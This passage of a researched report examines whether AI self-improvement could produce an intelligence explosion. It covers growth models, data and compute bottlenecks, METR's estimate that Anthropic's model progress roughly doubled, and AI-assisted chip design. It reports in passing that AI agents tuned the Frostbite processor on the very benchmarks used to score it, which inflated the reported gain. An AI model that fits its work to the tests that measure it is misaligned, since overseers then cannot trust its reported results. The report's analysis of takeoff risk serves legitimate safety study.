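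If improvement is continuous, only a narrow family of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach a singularity. Such growth is the normal case in Ord's model, where improvement comes in separate rounds. A singularity in that model requires gains that add up without limit and rounds that shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is one even if each round adds only 1/n to A.

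In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the growth equation for software. They assume that each improvement immediately makes new ideas harder to find but adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, a delay of three months replaces the singularity at about 19 months with growth in which efficiency eventually squares about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements take effect at once, as changes to scaffolding nearly do.

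Ord finds it plausible that once the generation time reaches its minimum, each round would still multiply capability by the same factor. Growth would then be exponential again, though much faster than when people did the research. It would later level off as AI approached some ceiling, which could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. For example, the best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible algorithm, or AI systems might become too complex to keep improving.

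Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't conclude that the pace of progress would be safe. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, since growth rates over a limited period can't show whether a singularity lies ahead.

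### Training data

The simulations also leave out any shortage of training data. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that such a shortage would slow an explosion by years. AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job, such as judging which experiments are worthwhile and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done. More efficient learning can't extract knowledge from data that don't exist. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, adds that a shortage of human experts limits how fast anyone can build good environments.

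Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the amount of data needn't keep growing, because better software by definition gets the same capability from less compute and less data. Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and human-written software. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and more compute.

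New methods create another problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new design. AI that matches human researchers on existing methods might therefore fall behind them on the ones it invents.

Forethought argues that both problems would slow each step by about the same factor, so later steps would still be faster than earlier ones. In its example, an explosion takes four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a shortage of data, those steps might take six months and one and a half months. Forethought would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long.

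The reply depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew as AI moved further from anything people had written about, it would have the same effect as a larger β and could stop the acceleration. It might also shrink, because AI that learns from a few examples wouldn't need millions of tutorials. Forethought and Reed disagree less about the period before AI research is fully automated, which is the point where the simulations begin. Forethought accepts that missing data might significantly delay full automation.

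### Losses along the way

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI will improve itself but lose too much along the way for a fast take-off. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One reason is that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. Lambert also recalls the excitement about automated machine learning between 2017 and 2022. Its methods searched for better model designs and settings but never changed Lambert's work as a researcher.

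Another reason is that extra agents add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for their agents. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of workers. If p is 90%, even unlimited workers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Lambert also mentions company politics as a smaller obstacle, since people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

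These losses count more against a lasting acceleration than against a large speed-up. A tenfold limit would still allow Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of an eightfold initial speed-up. Several of the losses come from human supervision and would disappear with full automation, but similar AI copies would still duplicate one another's work.

Lambert doubted in March 2026 that AI would soon make the novel discoveries that new paradigms require. Li and colleagues report that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. The manuscripts show that AI can produce many new results, at least where it can check its answers. They are weaker evidence against Lambert's point about combining many ideas in one model, because combining ideas has no single answer to check.

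## What has happened as AI took over research work inside AI companies?

Simulations of an intelligence explosion usually start once AI does all AI research. No company has reached that point, but by 2026 AI was doing enough of the research at Anthropic that outside evaluators looked for an effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic was also adding chips rapidly, so it is hard to tell how much of any speed-up would have happened without the new chips.

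### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. The number of lines each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

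Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't carry over to real training runs.

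Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

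In one experiment, agents ran a whole project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents may therefore produce promising small-scale results much faster than a company can find the chips to check them at full scale.

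### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, with which some colleagues disagree, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what it implies. If researchers write M times as much code and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model is:

research labour = M^c

Here c is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. If c is one half, producing eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

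This estimate hardly depends on whether coding and other research tasks are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers shift time from coding to other tasks, so they must code more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount. The gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

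The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most, which would reduce the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.8, a value near the middle of that range, cuts Anthropic's increase from eightfold to 4.4-fold and the productivity gain to about twofold. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5.

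Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

All quantities equal 1 before AI assistance. This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, with slightly more weight on labour than on compute. Greenblatt thinks it works for increases of up to about 30-fold, but he is unsure of the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse.

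Greenblatt also assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then:

overall pace = 2/3 × pace of software progress + 1/3

The table applies both formulas to Kwa's simplest model, assuming experiment compute grows at its usual rate. Each figure is a multiple of the level before AI assistance.

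| Measure | Code at face value | Allowing for wordier code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 | 4.4 |
| Research labour | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.5 | 1.3 |

An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with a rise of only 30% to 50% in the pace of AI progress.

Surveys of staff are no more reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By Greenblatt's formulas, that would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely and guessed about 1.55. One reason for the gap is that people can interpret the question differently. A researcher might finish this week's tasks four times as fast with AI, but many of those tasks might not have been worth doing without it. METR (2026) judged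 that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. In METR's trial with software developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although inexperience with the tools explains part of that.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which avoids relying on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show the gain over working without AI. It also covers one well-defined task and measures human time, which is only one of the inputs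 to research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with access that outsiders rarely get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

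The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the benchmarks, most of which METR thought fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic had a slow period before October 2025, the comparison exaggerates the later speed-up.

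Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that with public models alone, a single jump at Mythos could explain much of the pattern. Adding more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. But measurement is getting harder because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with public models.

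Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times. It is uncertain how far this speedup extends to open-ended work.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. New methods can also accelerate progress. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at run time.

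METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's conclusions about causes deserve some weight because it saw the data, but outsiders can test little beyond the benchmark trend.

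### Why doubling progress takes far more than twice the labour

If AI labour caused the whole doubling, it must have increased far more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a three-step calculation to estimate the increase.

The first step separates software from training compute. Training compute did not speed up, so any speedup has to come from software. To double the overall pace, software must advance 2.5 times as fast if it normally provides two thirds of progress, or three times as fast if it provides half. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

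The second step accounts for the compute used in experiments. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and compute stays on its usual path, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times the labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, a pace 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour. That figure is sensitive to the exponent on labour, falling to 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and rising to 21 with one of 0.3.

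The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose software has advanced at 2.5 times its old rate for four months. The company has made ten months of progress, so it now faces ideas as hard as those it would normally have reached six months later. By then it would also have had six more months of hiring. If research staff normally grow 2.4-fold a year, AI must make up for the missing growth, a further factor of about 1.5. That raises the required labour from 6.25 times the normal level to about 10 times, which is Cotra's estimate. If AI also had to replace six months of growth in experiment compute, and compute normally quadruples each year, the figure would be nearly 20 times. Cotra says the true figure could plausibly be substantially more or less than tenfold.

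Tenfold here means the same people do everything ten times as fast. As a rule of thumb, doubling a workforce is equivalent to a 1.6-fold speed-up, so a company would need about 30 times as many staff to match a tenfold one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this fits the calculation well. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that labour, rather than extra experiments, caused all of the acceleration.

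### Did faster researchers also get more chips?

Tadepalli disputes that last assumption. When AI makes researchers more productive, each extra experiment is worth more, so a company has a reason to give them more compute.

In Greenblatt's formula, suppose AI multiplies research labour by K and the company multiplies experiment compute by C. The value of one more unit of compute is then proportional to (K/C)^0.55. Before AI arrived, the company presumably added compute until another unit was only just worth its cost. If neither that cost nor the value of progress has changed, it will keep adding compute until C equals K. The pace of software progress then rises by:

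K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour contributes 55% of this rise and compute contributes 45%. Applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, the split gives AI 44% of the acceleration and compute 36%, with other causes making up the remaining 20%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, lists the assumptions that could restore AI's share to 80%:

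- **Compute becomes more expensive as the company uses more of it.** The cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In that case, a company whose researchers became four times as productive would add only about half as much compute again.
- **The company adjusts slowly.** Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since leading companies pay such close attention to how they use compute.
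- **Labour matters much more than compute.** Tadepalli considers a 90–10 split implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute.

If labour and compute are complements, costs would have to rise even more steeply. AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost of an extra unit rose fourfold with each doubling.

The interviews give some support to Tadepalli's account. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its training runs any faster. The absence of a bottleneck in experiment compute doesn't settle it either if the reason is that Anthropic can keep adding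 chips.

But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the public spending figures suggest a smaller increase. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so only growth above the old trend could help explain a change in pace. The fourfold annual growth that You reports goes back to 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on compute. Spending on research and development compute grew at about the same rate between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Total spending in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

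For compute to match labour while software progressed at 2.5 times its old rate, experiment compute would have needed to reach 2.5 times its trend, or about ten times its level a year earlier. The spending figures don't show an increase that large. AI's share may therefore be between 44% and 80%, unless chips became much cheaper or the company moved a lot of compute into experiments from other uses.

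Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments because they only became worthwhile once AI could set them up. That is a reasonable way to describe what AI caused at Anthropic, but it is the wrong measure for a software-only singularity, in which the extra chips for those experiments would not be available.

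The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but a private version of the same report gave a central estimate of a speedup just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

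### Evidence from other developers

The public evidence on OpenAI is more informative about compute than about automation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research and development compute from 2018 to 2025 with the length of tasks its models could complete. Both grew exponentially. In the paper's model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve task length growth. The two trends alone can't establish this relationship, because OpenAI's staff and revenue were also growing. The data also end before 2026, when internal coding agents began to use a rapidly rising share of OpenAI's research compute.

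METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is the closest comparison that covers companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic. It measures how fast models improved and does not separate the effect of AI labour from the effects of hiring, compute or new methods.

AI companies also have a feedback loop through their customers, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This loop could speed up AI progress even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself, and benchmark scores alone would not show which loop was responsible.

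### What might have happened on fixed chips

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much the growth in compute mattered. Suppose that by October 2026 software at Anthropic was progressing at 2.5 times its old rate, and that experiment compute normally quadruples each year. The table shows what the pace would have been if the company had stopped adding chips in October 2025. The first column assumes that experiment compute had followed its usual trend, and the second assumes that it had risen above that trend by as much as AI raised labour.

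| Multiple of the old level or pace | Compute on trend | Compute matched labour |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour, relative to trend | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Software progress with growing compute | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Software progress after a year on fixed chips | 1.3 | 0.9 |

In the first case, most of the speed-up disappears. In the second, software progresses slightly more slowly than it did before AI took over any of the work. Overall AI progress would slow further, because training runs would also stop growing.

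These figures are probably too low, because slower progress would have left more easy ideas for later, and the formula ignores that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. But the result does not depend on a strict compute bottleneck, since Greenblatt's formula puts no ceiling on the pace. AI can cause most of a twofold acceleration at a company without creating a software feedback loop that would keep accelerating on the chips the company already owns.

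The benchmark trend also can't show whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating, because METR's main estimate compares average rates before and after a single date. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Cotra's third step, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace, which is a reason to take continued acceleration seriously. If the number of chips were fixed, that contribution would have to grow even faster to make up for the experiments that would have run on new chips.

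## Can AI raise computing power by designing better chips?

Better chip designs can increase the computing power that existing factories produce. In the chip design loop, AI improves the design, factories manufacture the new chips, and those chips run more AI, which then works on the next design. The loop doesn't require new factories, but each improved design helps only once new chips are made, whereas a better algorithm can often run on every chip a company already owns.

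Davidson and colleagues count all the research and design work behind chips as part of this loop, including the work of Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and ASML. Chip design happens almost entirely on computers, while improving manufacturing methods requires trials in factories. AI's results so far are nearly all in design.

### From architecture to installed chip

Engineers first choose an architecture, which sets out the chip's processing units, its memory and how data moves between them. They then describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, run simulations to check that the circuits behave correctly (verification), and decide where every component and wire will go (layout). At "tape-out" they send the finished layout to the factory. According to Merritt's *Silicon Volley*, Nvidia's H100 has tens of billions of transistors, and several teams may work on such a chip for as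 long as two years.

| Stage | Typical time | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and circuit design | Part of a total of 18 to 24 months for all design work | Yes |
| Verification | More than half of the design time, overlapping with other stages | Yes |
| Layout | Up to months for placing the large blocks by hand | Yes |
| First silicon | 14 to 20 weeks, then about 6 for packaging and testing | Hardly |
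| Correcting faults | Another round of manufacture if the fault is serious | Yes, by preventing faults |
| Volume production | About 12 months to match the existing stock of AI chips | Hardly, in existing factories |
| Installation | Several months | Partly |

The total design time comes from 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, which reports that AI is now cutting it to less than a year. The share for verification comes from the Wilson Research Group's regular industry surveys, and the manufacturing times come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group. Davidson and colleagues estimate the 12 months for volume production from how quickly Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. They note that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, and that a developer could collect enough chips for a large training run sooner by devoting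 more of them to training.

Faults cause more delay than the table suggests. In the 2024 Wilson survey, only 14% of custom chip projects got a working product from their first silicon. AI that found more errors before tape-out could therefore save months of manufacturing, even though it can't speed up the factory.

A recent example is OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reports that going from initial design to tape-out took nine months, which Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says is half the typical time. But the size of the reduction depends on the starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, say design work began in mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast.

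Their dates imply that tape-out was in late 2025. Sample chips were running AI models in OpenAI's laboratory by June 2026, and in August the company still planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. So the steps after tape-out took longer than the nine months of design.

This limits how much faster design can speed up the loop. If manufacture, testing and installation take a year, a chip that needs 18 to 24 months of design takes 30 to 36 months in all. Cutting design to nine months would make the whole process about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, and cutting it to nothing would make it 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Companies can release chips more often by working on several generations at once, as OpenAI is doing, but AI that runs on a new chip can't help design chips that are already being manufactured.

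### What a better design adds

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute installed, and its factories add another 100 units a year with the current chip design. After one year, the stock doubles to 200. If the factories instead made the same number of chips with a design twice as good, they would add 200 units, and the stock would triple to 300.

The gain starts only when the new design reaches production. In the table, factory output stays constant and no chips wear out.

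| End of year | Old design | Better design from year 3 | Better design from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| 3 | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| 4 | 500 | 700 | 900 |

If engineers begin work now and production starts in year 3, the twofold improvement will have raised total compute by only 40% by the end of year 4, because most installed chips will still be old. A twofold gain in software at the end of year 2 would immediately make 300 units as useful as 600.

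Whether a chip is "twice as good" also depends on whether power or chips are scarce. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with, when running three publicly available models. These figures are based on each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips. The published figures imply that, per chip, Jalapeño did about 11% more work than Nvidia's on one model and about 17% less on another.

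A company short of electricity would therefore gain a lot from Jalapeño, while a company limited by the number of chips it can buy might gain nothing. If factory capacity is the limit, the relevant measure is work per silicon wafer. Each of the Nvidia chips contains two large pieces of processor silicon and Jalapeño only one, so Jalapeño may do roughly twice as much work per wafer.

Jalapeño is also an inference chip. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design it for training new models and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. It could run automated researchers, but it would help with training experiments mainly by serving customers, freeing other chips for those experiments.

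### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip is probably the best-known use of AI in chip design. It uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks, such as memory, so that the wires between components are short and not too crowded. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than ones that had taken engineers months. Google has since used it for several generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs.

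Other researchers doubted that the method was better than existing tools. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, built an open version and found that older techniques, including simulated annealing, often did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. The chip design researcher Igor Markov criticised the original comparisons and the lack of data needed to repeat them. Google's team replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had given it much less compute, and had stopped its training too early.

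Google's use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts are good enough for commercial chips, but not that the best conventional tools would have done worse. Outsiders can't run that comparison because Google's designs are confidential. The dispute matters less for the chip design loop than its prominence suggests, because placing blocks is one step in a process that takes 18 months or more. Even a large saving there would leave most of the time unchanged. Members of the AlphaChip team have since founded Ricursive, which aims to automate much more of the process. Investors valued the company at $4 billion, according to 虎嗅网.

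### Circuits, whole processors and design agents

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google adopted the simpler circuit for an upcoming TPU. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes such circuit improvements in a list of what leading AI systems can already do at high cost.

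OpenAI has taken this kind of work further. Its models improved Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, which let engineers fit more computing capacity onto the chip without missing their schedule. In November 2026 OpenAI described further work on AMD's chips and on processor cores that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the work with AMD condensed a year's development into less than five months. PPA stands for power, performance and area, the main quantities that chip designers trade off.

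A 14% improvement in a flagship product is commercially valuable but modest compared with the usual pace of hardware progress. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, or 14% roughly every four months. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things.

It's also hard to tell how much of Jalapeño's performance is due to AI. The 1.5- to 1.9-fold advantage is over other companies' chips, not over the chip that the same engineers would have designed without AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and the close cooperation between its hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear how much the companies had used AI beyond speeding up parts of the design and optimisation.

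AI agents can now design a simple processor from start to finish. devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt* describes how an agent from the start-up Verkor turned a short specification into a complete layout in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 GHz and was about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2010. The agent saved an impressive amount of labour, but the chip would not have been competitive at any time in the past decade.

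A more ambitious project produced a new processor architecture called Frostbite. Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) gives its performance per watt as 4.59 times that of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in the order they are written. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. The advantage was 3.83-fold on the other 15, which implies roughly sixfold on the ten. Part of the 4.59-fold advantage therefore comes from fitting the chip to its tests, though most of the gain carried over to the other 15 programs. The results come from simulation, and Frostbite is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip.

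Commercial tools are spreading quickly. Synopsys, one of the main makers of chip design software, expects to make seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Electronics360's *ChipAgents garners 120 chip deployments for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 semiconductor companies use one start-up's design and verification agents. Demand for such tools is strong. 虎嗅网 puts the industry's spending on design labour at more than $80 billion a year and reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to recruit engineers who know advanced design software. These figures don't measure how much better the resulting chips will be or how much sooner they will arrive.

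Fully automated design of a leading AI chip is also not close to routine. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in March 2026 that he dreams of asking a model for a new GPU and going skiing for a couple of days while it does the work, but that Nvidia still had some way to go.

Chip design requires compute, even with abundant automated engineers. Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to run millions of verification tests. More agents can write better tests and avoid redundant ones, but past some point they would have to wait for simulations to finish, much as AI researchers wait for experiments.

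### Gains that belong to the software loop

Some of the results that companies announce alongside new chips are software improvements. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve's changes to algorithms cut a language model's training time by 1%. That saving required no new hardware, so it would count towards a software-only singularity. The simpler TPU circuit would not count, because Google has to manufacture it first.

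Similarly, OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño's circuits, which is part of the chip design loop. They also write its kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a particular chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. Once the chips are installed, further gains of this kind can come as fast as new software can be written and deployed.

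The loops also affect each other. Davidson and colleagues expect better chips to make room for new software suited to them, so hardware progress might restart a slowed software loop. But fast software progress can make a specialised chip obsolete before it arrives. 虎嗅网 notes that companies have to predict years ahead what work their chips will do. If automated researchers replaced today's model designs within months, a chip built around those designs could lose much of its advantage before production finished. OpenAI tried to reduce this risk by making Jalapeño flexible and easy for AI to program. Shorter design cycles would reduce that risk further.

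### Returns to hardware research

The history of Moore's Law is better evidence on returns than any of these recent projects. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is a striking and often-cited example of diminishing returns, but it is compatible with a powerful feedback loop.

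From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. The return to research, r, is therefore:

r = 21/4.2 = 5

So density doubled five times for every doubling of research effort. Davidson and colleagues give the same figure for computing performance per dollar. This is far above the estimates of r for AI software, most of which lie between about 1 and 2. Ideas for improving chips did get much harder to find, but each improvement was so large that a workforce growing in proportion to chip performance would have easily kept up with the rising difficulty.

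Automated researchers would probably yield a lower return. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as companies' research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, so the figure of 18 includes equipment and materials, while AI would directly increase only labour. Even so, if labour and physical experiments combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, an r of 5 is enough for progress to accelerate as long as labour's weight is above a fifth. If they are complements, a shortage of experiments would end the acceleration, as in software.

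Transistors became denser mainly because companies learned to manufacture smaller ones, and AI has done little of that work. The history of AI chips gives more reason to expect gains from better design. In a 2023 talk, Dally broke down a thousandfold increase in the performance of a single Nvidia chip over about ten years into four factors: 16-fold from simpler number formats, 12.5-fold from more complex instructions, twofold from skipping some calculations, and only 2.5-fold from better manufacturing.

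Design therefore contributed far more than manufacturing over that decade, but companies can't repeat all of those gains. A chip that stores a number in 8 bits instead of 32 does more with the same silicon, but designers are already working with 4 bits and can't go below one. AI may find new ideas of comparable value, but Moore's Law and Nvidia's gains over that decade don't guarantee that enough of them exist.

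Even a large improvement in hardware research would not by itself transform the growth of compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year, so total compute has grown about 3.75-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, compute per dollar would grow 2.25-fold a year and total compute about 5.6-fold. Most of the recent growth has come from buying more chips, which depends on money and factory capacity.

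### Experiments in factories

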